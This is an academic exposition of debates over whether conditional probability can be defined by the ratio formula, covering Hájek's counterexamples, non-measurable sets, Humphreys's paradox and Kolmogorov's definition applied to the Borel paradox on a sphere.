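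Easwaran thinks that a gap is either an extreme case of imprecision or a proposition outside the scope of the person's credences. In the second case, the person has never considered or understood the proposition, so they have no credences conditional on it either. This is plausible for some propositions, but it doesn't fit Joe, since anyone who answers the question has considered whether he might toss the coin. Extreme imprecision fits better. Hájek admits that on some theories of credence, including van Fraassen's, a lack of judgment normally counts as imprecision over the whole range from 0 to 1. A genuine gap then requires something more, such as refusing to assign any probability because one thinks that the proposition has no chance value.

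Hájek gives a mathematical example of a missing chance. Suppose that chances are limiting relative frequencies, and that somebody tosses a coin on one day, skips a day, tosses it on the next two days, skips two, tosses it on the next four, skips four, and so on. After 6 days they have tossed it on 1/2 of them, after 10 days on 7/10, after 14 days on 1/2 again, and after 22 days on 15/22, or about 0.68. The frequency keeps moving between 1/2 and roughly 2/3, so it has no limit, and "the coin is tossed today" has no chance on this theory. Yet the frequency of heads among the tosses can approach 1/2. A defender of the ratio formula can point out that the ratio is well defined for any finite number of days, and that these ratios have a limit even though their numerators and denominators don't. But as with Levi's coin, a limit of ratios is a more complicated analysis than the ratio formula.

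### Conditionals without an opinion on the antecedent

Huw Price reached a similar conclusion in 1986 by considering "if" sentences. He starts from Adams' Thesis, which links the assertability of "if A, then B" to the probability of B given A. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, calls the thesis well established and states it with conditional probability defined as the ratio.

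Price argues that Adams' Thesis and the ratio definition of conditional probability can't both be right. In Hájek's example, most of us would accept "If it is raining in Moscow, the ground in Moscow is wet", even though we often have no opinion about whether it is raining there. If accepting the sentence required a high ratio of P(rain and wet ground) to P(rain), we would need a credence in rain before we could accept it. We don't need one, so either the thesis or the definition is wrong. Hájek rejects the ratio definition, because the thesis sounds right as long as we read "conditional probability" in the ordinary way.

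An opponent could say that people have more opinions than they consciously form. Someone who has never thought about the weather in Moscow would still refuse to bet their house on rain there, which suggests that they have at least an imprecise credence. So Price's observation that we don't form a judgment about rain before accepting the sentence doesn't show that we lack a credence in rain, though it does count against the idea that we calculate the conditional credence from the unconditional ones.

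Hájek finds the same pattern in the way people defer to experts. Someone who trusts a weather forecaster should have a credence of 0.1 in rain, given that the forecaster announces a 10% chance of it. This requirement seems to concern their opinion of the forecaster, and it applies even if they have no credence about what the forecaster will announce. A bookmaker couldn't exploit them for lacking one. Similarly, we can believe that smoking makes lung cancer more probable for a stranger without assigning a probability to the stranger being a smoker.

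In all these examples the person could assign the missing probability if they wanted to. Hájek thinks there are also propositions for which this is impossible.

### A set that cannot have a probability

Suppose a dart is thrown at the interval from 0 to 1, treated as a circle so that moving past 1 leads back to 0. Suppose also that shifting all the points in a set by the same distance doesn't change the probability that the dart lands in the set. Hájek uses a standard construction by the mathematician Giuseppe Vitali to show that some sets then can't have a probability.

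First, we sort the points into families, putting two points in the same family if the distance between them is a ratio of whole numbers. For example, 1/4 and 3/4 are in the same family, but 1/4 and √2/2 are not. Then we choose one point from every family and call the set of chosen points C. There are uncountably many families and no rule for making the choices, so we need the axiom of choice to guarantee that C exists.

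Now shift C around the circle by each fraction from 0 up to but not including 1. The shifted copies have two important properties:

- No two copies overlap. If a point belonged to two copies, it would be a fractional distance from two different members of C. Those members would then be in the same family, but C contains only one point from each family.
- Together, the copies cover the whole circle. Every point is a fractional distance from the chosen member of its own family, so one of the shifts takes that member to the point.

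The fractions can be listed, so there are countably many copies. If C has a probability, every copy must have the same one, and by countable additivity these probabilities must add up to 1. But they add up to 0 if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive, just as in the lottery with one ticket for every whole number. So C is non-measurable, meaning that it has no probability.

Hájek holds that the probability that the dart lands in C, given that it lands in C, is nevertheless 1. The probability that an unrelated fair coin lands heads, given that the dart lands in C, is 1/2. The probability that a second, independent dart lands between 0 and 0.3, given that the first lands in C, is 0.3. The ratio formula gives none of these values, because P(C) is undefined. Kolmogorov's integral equation doesn't give them either, because C isn't in the sigma algebra of events to which the equation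 applies.

The defender might fill the gap by giving C a probability, but the distribution would then be "lumpy", as Hájek puts it, rather than uniform. If P(C) is 0.3, then P(C and C) / P(C) is 1, as it should be. But four copies of C can't all have probability 0.3, since the total would be 1.2. So either the dart would be more likely to land in C than in some shifted copy of it, or some copies would have no probability although C had one.

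Using a set of functions doesn't entirely avoid this. The set as a whole can be symmetric between C and its copies, because for each function that makes C more probable than a given copy, there can be another that makes that copy more probable than C to the same degree. But no function in the set assigns all the copies the same probability, although the original judgment about the dart was that they are equally probable.

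Giving up countable additivity would remove the contradiction for the circle. Hájek warns that this causes other problems, and Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that it doesn't help in three dimensions. Banach and Tarski proved that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, without stretching, into two balls of the original size. Suppose we choose a point at random from a cube, and that moving a set of points rigidly doesn't change its probability. If every piece had a probability, the probability of the ball would be twice itself, so it would be 0. Any small cube inside the ball would then have probability 0 too. But finitely many copies of a small cube can fill the original cube, which has probability 1. This contradiction requires adding only finitely many probabilities, so even without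 countable additivity, some of the pieces can't have a probability.

### Outside the scope of probability

Easwaran replies that if non-measurable sets are outside the scope of credence or chance, then there are no meaningful probabilities conditional on them either. On this view, heads given C has no probability, just as a model of a die assigns no probabilities to the weather. Hájek finds this unsatisfactory, because C entails C however strange C is. He also points out that the dart is certain to land in a non-measurable set, since the copies of C cover the circle. Non-measurability is also relative to a probability function. A function that assigns probability 1 to the dart landing on one particular point gives every set, including C, a probability of 0 or 1.

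The fact that C entails C is weak support, because the defender could add the same entailment clause as for conditions of probability zero. The coin is a better example. Dorr describes a case that makes such a condition look fairly ordinary. God has blessed a non-measurable set of points on the edge of a disc, and a lamp lights whenever a fair spinner stops at one of them. "The lamp will light" is easy to understand, and someone watching the spinner may well wonder how confident to be in it. If a fair coin has no connection with the spinner, the probability of heads given that the lamp lights seems to be 1/2.

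Hájek has since argued, with Isaacs and Hawthorne in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, that such propositions can have imprecise probabilities, and that this is much better than having no probability. The bounds for a non-measurable set come from the measurable sets inside it and those that contain it. If the sets inside it have probabilities of up to 0.25, and the sets containing it have probabilities down to 0.75, its imprecise probability runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Another non-measurable set might have bounds of 0 and 0.0001. A person would surely prefer to bet on the first, and we lose this difference if we say that neither has a probability.

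If this is right, C has an imprecise probability and is no longer an example of a condition with no probability at all. A defender of the ratio can deal with imprecision by dividing separately for each function, but this requires interpreting imprecise probabilities as sets of precise ones, which Isaacs and colleagues reject. With only the upper and lower bounds, there is nothing obvious to divide, and Dorr notes that there is no natural definition of conditional upper and lower credences in terms of unconditional ones.

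Dorr mentions one possible definition, which takes the highest and lowest ratios across every way of extending the person's precise credences to the propositions in question. For the lamp and the coin, this gives a range from 0 to 1 instead of 1/2, because some extensions connect the coin with the lamp. The defender would have to exclude those by adding the judgment that "heads and the lamp lights" and "tails and the lamp lights" are equally probable.

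Thong proves that if we follow the newer proposal and give every set of points in a cube an imprecise probability, we must give up one of two plausible principles about comparing probabilities. One is that if C is at least as probable as B, and B is at least as probable as A, then C is at least as probable as A. The other is that adding the same alternative to two propositions, when it is incompatible with both, doesn't change which is more probable. Sets of precise functions satisfy both principles if "at least as probable" means at least as probable according to every function in the set. But then we can't say that each set of points is exactly as probable as its shifted copies.

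Dorr's objection concerns learning. Suppose God tosses a fair coin to decide whether to give you the strange spinner or an ordinary one, on which the blessed points fill a third of the circle. You spin it 30 times and the lamp lights 10 times. Dorr thinks you should obviously become more confident that you have the ordinary spinner. But the strange spinner's chance of producing the exact sequence you saw is imprecise between 0 and 1, while the ordinary spinner's is (1/3)^10 × (2/3)^20, about five in a billion. Updating with the upper bound of 1 for the strange spinner lowers your credence that you have the ordinary one from 1/2 to about five in a billion, and updating with the lower bound of 0 raises it to 1. So your credence spreads over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, when it should have gone up.

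Nobody has a satisfactory account of non-measurable conditions, which weakens them as evidence against the ratio analysis specifically. Its defender can keep the uniform distribution and say that calling a dart or spinner fair is a judgment only about measurable sets. This restriction is modest, since most people who call a spinner fair have never heard of non-measurable sets. But the defender still has no answer to the question about the lamp and the coin. Joe's coin is a more persuasive example, because the answer of 1/2 is just as clear and doesn't depend on the axiom of choice.

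### Whether the argument proves too much

Missing probabilities also underlie Barker and Piller's objection that Hájek's argument would equally refute the theorem P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). Hájek answered that the theorem is only a constraint, so a case with missing terms doesn't violate it, whereas an analysis has to cover every case.

The reply is sound, though limited. Plenty of people have thought that the probability of A given B consists in a ratio, so a conditional probability without a ratio is a problem for them. A probability without a sum raises no such problem, because nobody thinks that the probability that a die shows two consists in the sum of its probabilities of showing two in rainy and dry weather.

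A defender of the ratio analysis could call it partial, an account of what conditional probability is whenever the ratio exists. Hájek is willing to allow this, but a partial analysis does not explain the conditional probability in the case of Joe's coin. It would also be odd if a credence of 1/2 in heads, given that Joe tosses the coin, became a different kind of thing once we learned how often he tosses coins.

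The ratio formula needs amending even as a constraint, because Hájek applies it only when P(A and B) and P(B) are both precise. Suppose someone's credence in D ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, their credence in "heads and D" ranges from 0.5 to 0.6, and their credence in heads given D is 1/2. These credences conflict, since the ratio must be at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. But Hájek's constraint doesn't forbid them, because neither unconditional credence is precise. The natural remedy is to apply the constraint separately to each probability function in the person's set, as the defender of the ratio did in the election case. Hájek can do this without circularity, because he isn't trying to explain conditional probability in terms of anything else.

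## Whether every probability depends on a condition

Hájek also argues that unconditional probabilities are really conditional. Someone who says that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads assumes that the coin is balanced, that somebody will toss it and that nobody will catch it in mid-air. In Hájek's view, the probability only "superficially seems unconditional" and is in fact conditional on these tacit assumptions, and ultimately on all the speaker's evidence.

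In a passage that Hájek quotes, de Finetti made probabilities conditional on a person's information and also on "the mentality or psychology of the individual involved". Rényi's theory has a similar starting point, since it consists of a family of probability functions, one for each permitted condition. *Conditional probability and improper priors* (2020), which applies a theory of this kind to statistics, states that "all probabilities are conditional probabilities."

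Hájek adds that whenever P(A) exists, it equals P(A given T), where T is a necessary truth. But a conditional probability can exist without corresponding unconditional probabilities, as Joe's coin seems to show.

This argument differs from the one about tacit assumptions. The assumption that the coin is balanced is informative, and the probability of heads might change without it. T contains no information about the coin, so supposing T can't be what makes the probability 1/2.

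### Conditions and backgrounds

Easwaran agrees that probabilities usually depend on something, but he distinguishes conditions from backgrounds. A condition belongs to the probability function's domain, along with the events that have probabilities. A background determines which probability function we are using, and needn't have a probability itself.

His example is an urn with 3 white and 7 black balls, from which somebody draws two balls without putting the first one back. The second ball is black with probability 7/10, since each of the ten balls is equally likely to come second. If the first ball is white, 7 of the remaining 9 are black, so the probability rises to 7/9. The ratio formula gives the same answer:

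P(first white and second black) / P(first white) = (3/10 × 7/9) / (3/10) = 7/9.

In this example, "the first ball is white" is a condition with a probability of 3/10. The urn's contents are background, because both 7/10 and 7/9 depend on them but the calculation never uses a probability that the urn contains 3 white balls and 7 black ones.

A frequentist statistician, who identifies probabilities with frequencies in repeated experiments, thinks a hypothesis about the urn's contents has no probability, because the contents are a fact that doesn't vary when the draw is repeated. To distinguish such hypotheses from conditions, some statisticians write P(E; H), with a semicolon, when H is a hypothesis that determines the probabilities, and keep the vertical bar for conditions.

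But someone who treats probabilities as credences can treat the urn's contents as a condition. Suppose they think it equally likely that the urn holds 3 white and 7 black balls or 5 of each. Their credence that the first ball is white is then 1/2 × 3/10 + 1/2 × 5/10 = 0.4. If they see that it is white, their credence in the first hypothesis falls from 1/2 to 0.15/0.4 = 3/8, by Bayes' theorem. So the same fact can be background for one kind of probability and a condition for another.

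### What a credence depends on

De Finetti's "mentality or psychology" looks like a background. Two doctors with the same evidence K about a patient may have credences of 0.6 and 0.7 that the patient has a certain illness. If both are rational, no single probability function gives both values when conditionalised on K. Easwaran therefore thinks it more accurate to give each person a separate function at each time. That function already gives K probability 1, so P(illness) and P(illness given K) are equal, and neither is more fundamental.

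Conditional credences also depend on whose they are and when they are held. The doctors may disagree about the probability of recovery given a certain treatment, so a two-place function needs the same label for person and time as a one-place function. This dependence is therefore no reason to prefer either function.

The argument is stronger if evidence uniquely determines what it is rational to believe. One function then applies to everybody, and each person's rational credence in A is its value for A given their evidence. Levi's version allows for disagreement by giving each person a "confirmational commitment" that specifies what to believe given any body of knowledge. An advantage is that someone who stops trusting a piece of evidence can use their commitment to determine what to believe without it. But the commitment must then cover the loss of any belief at all, which is demanding.

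Even on these views, we can ask what someone with no evidence should believe. We can write the answer as P(A given T), but Easwaran finds it just as reasonable to write P(A) and call it unconditional. The important question is then whether these initial probabilities determine all the others, which brings us back to the problem cases for the ratio.

### Chances and Humphreys's paradox

On Lewis's view, today's chances are yesterday's chances conditioned on what has happened in between. If time had a beginning, the chances at that moment weren't conditional on any earlier history. If it had no beginning, there is no moment from which all the other chances derive, so the unconditional chances at every time seem equally basic.

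History doesn't determine chances by itself either. Easwaran imagines two worlds that each contain only a series of independent coin tosses. The chance of tails is 0.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. Even if the first six tosses had the same results in both worlds, the chances for the seventh would differ. The difference comes from the world itself, which he treats as a background.

The propensity theory ties each chance to an experimental set-up, so a coin's chance of landing heads might be written as P(heads given toss). The philosopher Paul Humphreys found a difficulty with this. Bayes' theorem lets us reverse any conditional probability, so there should also be a probability of the toss given heads. But if a propensity is a tendency to produce something, a coin that has landed heads has no tendency to produce the earlier toss.

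One of his examples became known as Humphreys's paradox. A source emits a photon, which has a chance of 0.5 of hitting a half-silvered mirror. If the photon hits the mirror, it may pass through. Two claims both seem true:

- The chance of hitting the mirror is 0.5 whether or not the photon later passes through, because later events don't influence earlier ones.
- The chance of hitting the mirror given that the photon passes through is 1, because it can't pass through without hitting it.

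Together, these claims imply that 0.5 = 1. As *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* reports, Humphreys rejects the second claim and concludes that propensities don't obey the usual rules for conditional probability. McCurdy rejects the first. Wesley Salmon instead treated the failure of these rules as a problem for the propensity theory.

The same piece argues that both claims are true because "given" has a different meaning in each. The first is about which set-up produces the photon's behaviour, and changing what happens at the mirror doesn't change the chance of reaching it. The second is about two outcomes within one set-up. If half of the photons that hit the mirror pass through, the chance that a photon passes through is 0.25, and so is the chance that it both hits the mirror and passes through. The chance that it hit the mirror, given that it passes through, is therefore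 0.25/0.25 = 1. Given that it doesn't pass through, the chance is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Weighting these by the chances of passing through and not passing through gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is the overall chance of hitting the mirror.

At first sight the paradox helps Hájek, since P(heads given toss) would be a conditional probability that isn't a ratio. But it would cause just as much trouble for his proposed replacement. The axiom of Popper's that Hájek singles out is

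P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

Since "A and B" is the same as "B and A", we can swap A and B on the right, and Bayes' theorem follows wherever the divisor is not zero. A probability that cannot be inverted therefore breaks Popper's rules as well as Kolmogorov's. If the set-up is a background, both sets of rules still hold, so the paradox mostly supports Easwaran's view.

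### Measuring a particle

Hájek's main scientific example is the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of measurement results in quantum mechanics. For instance, the chance that a particle is found to be "spin-up", given that somebody measures its spin in a particular direction, may be 1/2. The ratio formula would also need a chance that somebody makes the measurement, and he argues that quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, because the Born rule only covers measurement results. To get a chance for the decision to measure, we would have to treat the decision as the result of a "super-measurement", which would itself need a chance, and so on.

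Hájek admits that measurements have probabilities on most of the main interpretations of quantum mechanics. But he objects that this is controversial, particularly if measuring is a free choice, and that a formula for conditional probability shouldn't commit us to an answer. It is also implausible that the chance of spin-up given a measurement is undefined, because laboratory results match the predicted value so well.

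The defender can accept all of this and treat the measurement as background. The choice of measurement then determines the probability function, which gives spin-up a chance of 1/2. We can still calculate conditional probabilities as ratios using that function. Suppose the physicist measures the same particle twice in a row in the same direction. Under ideal conditions the results agree, so the second result has a chance of 1/2 of being spin-up, but a chance of (1/2)/(1/2) = 1 given that the first was spin-up.

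Hájek could object that physicists do say "given that we measure the spin", and that he was writing about the ordinary concept those words express. However, people also say "given that the urn contains 3 white balls", and a frequentist can't treat that as a condition. The spin example works only if the measurement is the kind of thing that can have a chance but happens to lack one. It is thought to lack one because free choices don't result from chance processes, and that suggests it isn't the kind of thing that can have a chance.

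Credences are different, because a person can treat the measurement as an ordinary condition. A colleague who is 40% confident that the physicist will measure the spin can have a credence of 0.2 that she will measure it and get spin-up. The ratio formula then gives the colleague a credence of 1/2 in spin-up given the measurement.

### Probabilities for one's own choices

Similarly, in Jeffrey's decision theory, a player deciding between a fair die and a loaded one needs the probability of a six given each choice. Several philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Levi, hold that people can't rationally have credences about which option they will choose while they are still deciding. If so, P(I throw the loaded die) doesn't exist, and the ratio that has it as a denominator is undefined. In 2003 Hájek used this as an argument against the ratio formula, assuming these philosophers were right.

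Spohn's case rests partly on an argument about betting, which Rabinowicz discusses in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and somebody offers them a bet that they will order red. A £1 stake that returns £6 gives the diner a profit of £5 for ordering red, and so does a £100 stake that returns £105. The diner should take either bet and order red if £5 is enough to make red the better choice, and otherwise refuse both. If the bets were on the weather, the first would be worth taking at a credence above about 17%, but the second only above about 95%. Since the odds make no difference to the diner's decision, there is no betting rate to identify with a credence that they will order red.

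Levi makes a different argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). He claims that people who have credences about their options must be certain that they will choose rationally, and so certain that they won't take any option that the principles of rational choice exclude. Levi doesn't count an option as available if the person is certain they won't take it, so the principles have nothing left to exclude.

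In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek later rejected these arguments, although he would have welcomed more examples of missing probabilities. He answers Levi that rational people can doubt their own rationality and may need time to work out which option is best. He also argues that a bet can change the credence it is supposed to measure. For example, he is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

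He also points out that the missing probabilities would leave other propositions without probabilities too. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Then he couldn't have a credence that she will worry, since it would have to equal his credence that he will go to Iraq, which he lacks.

If Hájek is right, choices are usually ordinary conditions with a positive credence, so the ratio exists. The exceptions are options that someone is certain not to take. In his example, the diner could also order a shot of petrol. To compare the petrol with the wine, they need the probability of becoming ill given that they drink the petrol, even if their credence that they will drink it is 0. This is a good example against the ratio formula, but the probability of the condition is zero, not missing.

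If Spohn and Levi are right, we could instead treat the choice as a background, with one probability function for each option. This suits causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. It doesn't suit Jeffrey's theory, where an act can also be evidence about things it doesn't cause, so the act has to be in the domain of the person's credence function.

### Frequencies and logical relations

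The claim that all probabilities are conditional is most convincing for actual frequencies. The frequency of heart attacks depends on whether we mean heart attacks among all Americans or among American men in their forties. The group we choose, called the reference class, is a genuine condition because we can swap it with the outcome and ask what fraction of heart attack victims are American men in their forties. Adding a condition, such as smoking, gives a smaller reference class. Easwaran concludes that without a reference class we would have only a number of heart attacks, which isn't a probability.

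But the ratio also works best for the frequency interpretation. If 10 of the 50 smokers in a village have had heart attacks, the frequency among smokers is 10/50 = 0.2. The numerator and denominator are counts, so we don't need to take the conditional frequency as primitive. So all probabilities can be conditional even though we can define each one in terms of something else.

Keynes's logical probabilities also relate two propositions. On this view, "the probability of B given A is 2/3" means that A goes two-thirds of the way to entailing B. A and B can each be any proposition, so A is a condition rather than a background.

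Easwaran suggests a reply based on ordinary logic. We can describe logic as the study of what follows from what, or as the study of theorems, which follow from no premises. These descriptions are equivalent because B follows from A exactly when "if A then B" is a theorem. Perhaps P(A) could likewise measure how close A is to being a theorem, and we could calculate conditional probabilities from these values.

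We can't calculate a conditional probability as the probability of a material conditional. For a fair die, the material conditional "if the number is even, it is two" is true for one, two, three and five, so its probability is 4/6, whereas P(two given even) is 1/3. We would have to use the ratio formula or some extension of it. So for logical probability, too, the argument depends on whether unconditional probabilities determine the conditional ones.

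### From special case to basic notion

P(A) always equals P(A given T), so unconditional probability is a special case of conditional probability. It doesn't follow that conditional probability is conceptually prior, because a general notion can sometimes be defined from its special case. Distance from London, for example, is a special case of distance between two places. If all the places lie on one straight railway line running north from London, their distances from London determine every other distance, so we can define the general notion from the special case. On an ordinary map we can't, because two towns that are each 50 miles from London could be next to each other or 100 miles apart.

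In Rényi's theory, it can be hard to tell which kind of example we have. According to Taraldsen, Rényi proved in 1970 that a single measure can represent any conditional probability space, as Rényi then defined it. For points on the whole real line, the measure could be length. This gives conditional probabilities but no P(A given T), because the line's total length is infinite. That supports Hájek, because the conditional probabilities exist without unconditional ones. But the measure, which applies to one set at a time, still determines them all, as the counts did in the village.

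*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) keeps Kolmogorov's order but allows the total probability to be infinite. *Conditional probability and improper priors* notes that a single measure of this kind doesn't generate every space allowed by Rényi's original, more general theory of 1955.

Hájek's stronger argument is that a conditional probability can exist when the corresponding unconditional probabilities don't. If quantum measurements are background conditions and people can have credences about their own choices, his best remaining example is a credence about Joe's coin. This example doesn't fit easily with Popper's system, in which every pair of propositions in the domain has a conditional probability. If "Joe tosses the coin" is in the domain, it must have a probability given the tautology T, and that is its unconditional probability. To keep the example, Hájek needs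 a two-place function that leaves some pairs without a value.

Even philosophers who share Hájek's conclusion may object to the argument from T. Anjum and colleagues think conditional probability is primitive because "if" expresses a real connection, such as the one between dropping a fragile glass and its breaking. They deny that "I'll flunk if I study and I'll flunk if I don't" is a proper conditional, because its point is that studying makes no difference. Supposing T never makes a difference either, so by their standard P(A given T) would hardly count as a conditional probability. The equation P(A) = P(A given T) then couldn't show that unconditional probabilities are really conditional.

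In one sense, unconditional probability might come first. People often explain "the probability of A given B" by asking us to suppose that B is true and then asking how probable A is. That last question doesn't mention a condition, so someone who understands the explanation seems to need the idea of A simply being probable. The explanation doesn't provide a formula for P(A given B), but it suggests that a notion can be indefinable without being the first one we grasp.

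The equation with T therefore adds little unless there are conditional probabilities that the unconditional ones do not determine. The most promising candidates are those whose condition has probability zero, such as the dart landing on an exact point. Kolmogorov's general definition is an attempt to calculate these from unconditional probabilities by considering a family of conditions at once.

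## Kolmogorov's general definition and the sphere

A fair die shows a high number (four, five or six) with probability 1/2. We can also reach this answer by considering odd and even numbers separately. One of the three odd numbers is high, and so are two of the three even ones, so

P(high) = P(high given odd) × P(odd) + P(high given even) × P(even) = 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.

This is an instance of the law of total probability, which holds for any finite partition whose members all have positive probability. People usually use the law to calculate P(A) from conditional probabilities. Kolmogorov's general definition instead takes the unconditional probabilities as given and requires the conditional ones to satisfy the law. This requirement can apply even when every member of the partition has probability zero, which is why the definition is the main defence of the standard axioms against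 examples like the dart.

### From a sum to an integral

The law needs two changes before it can serve as a definition. A single equation for P(A) doesn't determine the conditional probabilities, since P(high) would also be 1/2 if P(high given odd) and P(high given even) were both 1/2. Kolmogorov therefore requires the law to hold for every part of the partition as well as for the whole. For the odd numbers alone, P(high given odd) × 1/2 = P(high and odd) = 1/6, so P(high given odd) must be 1/3.

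The other change replaces the sum with an integral. Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei (2016), in *Conditioning using conditional expectations*, introduce the idea with a point chosen at random from a square with sides of length 1. We can divide the square into horizontal lines, one for each height. Every line has probability 0, so multiplying each conditional probability by the probability of its line would always give 0.

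Let A be the event that the point is closer to the left side than to the bottom. On the line at height y, the points in A are those less than y from the left side, so the natural value for the probability of A given that line is y. Integrating y over the heights from 0 to c gives c²/2, the area of the part of A below height c. So the values for the lines fit the unconditional probabilities, even though each line has probability zero. Levi's coin works in the same way, with the chance of heads in place of the height.

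In general, let g(x) be the probability of A given the member of the partition that contains the outcome x. Kolmogorov's requirement is that

∫_C g(x) dP(x) = P(A and C)

for every event C that consists of whole members of the partition. The left side is the average of g over C, multiplied by P(C). To calculate it, we approximate g from below by functions with only finitely many values, multiply each value by the probability of getting it within C, and add up the results. The integral is the smallest number that none of these totals exceeds. Kolmogorov himself stated the requirement for a smaller sigma algebra inside the algebra of all events. In the examples here, the smaller algebra contains just the events C.

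The Radon-Nikodym theorem, completed by 1930, guarantees that for any event A and any smaller sigma algebra, some function g satisfies the equation. It also guarantees that two such functions can differ only on a set of outcomes with probability zero. Gyenis and colleagues stress that the theorem shows only that g exists, not how to find it. In practice, people calculate g from probability densities, as we did informally for the square.

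If a member B of the partition has positive probability, the ratio formula follows. The function g has a single value v throughout B. When C is B, the integral is v × P(B), and the equation requires this to equal P(A and B). So v = P(A and B) / P(B).

This value is the same for every partition that contains B, so people using the ratio formula don't need to specify a partition. But if B has probability zero, the equation for C = B becomes 0 = 0, so any constraint on the value has to come from the rest of the partition.

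### One circle and three answers

Hájek took his example of the equator from a problem that the French mathematician Émile Borel published in 1909. Somebody chooses a point at random on a sphere, so that regions of equal area are equally probable. A great circle (a circle that divides the sphere in half, like the equator) has no area and therefore has probability 0. The problem is to find the probability that the point is on a certain part of a great circle, given that it is on that circle.

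Easwaran works through a version that uses latitudes. The fraction of the sphere's surface between latitudes a and b is (sin b − sin a)/2, if we count southern latitudes as negative. Let the polar region consist of all points beyond 60 degrees north or 60 degrees south. The sine of 60 degrees is √3/2, so each of its two caps covers (1 − √3/2)/2 of the surface, and

P(polar region) = (2 − √3)/2, or about 0.134.

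Now let G be the great circle that contains the Greenwich meridian and its continuation on the far side of the globe. The polar region takes up 120 of the 360 degrees of G. If equal arcs of G are equally probable, the probability of the polar region given G is 1/3.

But G is also one of a family of great circles through the two poles, which we can call meridian circles, that together cover the sphere. They all meet at the poles, but if we delete those two points, which have probability zero, the circles form a partition. Turning the globe about its axis can move any meridian circle to the position of any other while the polar region stays where it is, so it seems that the polar region should have the same probability given each circle. These probabilities must average 0.134, so each must be 0.134. By the same reasoning, the part of a meridian circle within 30 degrees of the equator has probability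 1/2, although it is also only a third of the circle's length.

We can keep G and the polar region where they are but choose new poles at the two points where G crosses the equator. G is a meridian circle for these poles too. The parts of G that were within 30 degrees of an old pole are now within 30 degrees of the new equator, so their conditional probability rises from 0.134 to 1/2, although the point, the circle and the region have not changed.

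We could also choose poles that make G the equator. G is then one of the parallels, the circles of constant latitude. Turning the globe about this new axis moves each arc of a parallel onto an equal arc of the same parallel. Gyenis and colleagues show that the integral equation then has a solution in which equal arcs are equally probable. This solution gives the answer we would expect from the lengths, 1/3.

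| Family of circles to which G belongs | Probability of the polar region given G |
|---|---|
| Meridian circles through the original poles | (2 − √3)/2, about 0.134 |
| Meridian circles through poles moved 90 degrees along G | 1/2 |
| Parallels, with G as the equator | 1/3 |

Hájek himself asked how probable it is that the point is in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator. The problem is easy to miss with this question, because the answer is 1/2 for all three kinds of family. Each kind gives equal weight to points on opposite sides of the globe, and half of a great circle contains exactly one point from each opposite pair. If he had asked about a sixth of the equator, the answer would have varied.

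### Wedges and bands

The three answers correspond to three ways of shrinking regions of positive probability down to the circle. The ratio formula applies to each region, so we can see where the answers come from without the integral equation.

The first region, between two nearby meridian circles, is a pair of thin wedges on opposite sides of the globe. On the Earth, a wedge one degree across is about 111 kilometres wide at the equator, half as wide at 60 degrees, and narrows to nothing at the poles, so most of its area is far from the poles. The polar region contains 0.134 of the wedges' area however thin they are, so the limit is also 0.134.

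A band of points within a fixed distance of G has uniform width. As the band narrows, the fraction of its area in the polar region approaches 1/3. If we move the poles along G to the old equator and use wedges again, the wedges are widest at the old poles and taper to nothing at the old equator. As they narrow, the fraction approaches 1/2.

Gyenis and colleagues make the same point with a computer program that generates random points on a sphere. If the program chooses a meridian at random and then a latitude, with all latitudes equally likely, a third of its points will be in the polar region, which has only 13.4% of the surface, so they crowd around the poles. To cover the sphere evenly, the program has to choose latitudes near the equator more often, in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. If it instead chooses a parallel first, with longer parallels proportionately more likely, it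 should then treat all the points on that parallel alike. These last two methods both distribute points evenly over the sphere, and each uses the conditional probabilities that go with its own family of circles.

Hájek considers defining conditional probability as a limit of this kind. He objects that we could approach the equator through strips that are wider in the west than in the east, which would make the probability of the western hemisphere more than 1/2. To exclude these strips, we would need a reason that doesn't assume the right answer is 1/2.

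The integral equation doesn't determine which partition to use. Suppose the strips around the equator are always twice as wide in the west as in the east, so that the limit is 2/3. We can divide the area around the equator into curves that run twice as far from it in the west as in the east, with the equator as one of the curves. Given the equator as a member of this partition, Kolmogorov's definition assigns the western hemisphere a probability of 2/3. The partition is unnatural, but the definition allows it. So when Hájek cites Kolmogorov's definition as confirming the intuitive answer of 1/2, he needs to specify the partition.

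### Why not choose one answer

The obvious way to avoid this is to make equal arcs of any great circle equally probable, whichever family the circle comes from. The polar region then has probability 1/3 given every meridian circle, but its unconditional probability is 0.134. Someone about to learn which meridian circle the point is on would know in advance that, whichever circle it was, their credence in the polar region would rise from 0.134 to 1/3.

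Conglomerability rules this out. A probability function is conglomerable for a partition if P(A) always lies between the lowest and highest of A's probabilities given the partition's members, or between the limits they approach if there is no lowest or highest. Any function that obeys the ratio formula has this property for a finite partition, because P(A) is a weighted average of those conditional probabilities. Easwaran argues that we should keep it in infinite cases too, because an experiment's result would hardly be evidence for a hypothesis if the experiment were certain beforehand to confirm it. He also mentions arguments that violating conglomerability exposes people to sure losses on bets and makes their expected credences less accurate.

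If we require conglomerability for every event of positive probability that consists of whole members of the partition, it is equivalent to the integral equation and therefore determines almost all the conditional probabilities.

To see why, suppose two functions g and h both satisfy the equation for the same event A, but g exceeds h by at least 1/100 throughout some set C of members with positive total probability. The average of g over C would be at least 1/100 more than the average of h. But both averages have to equal P(A and C) / P(C), so this is impossible. The same argument works for any positive difference, so the two functions can disagree only about members whose total probability is zero.

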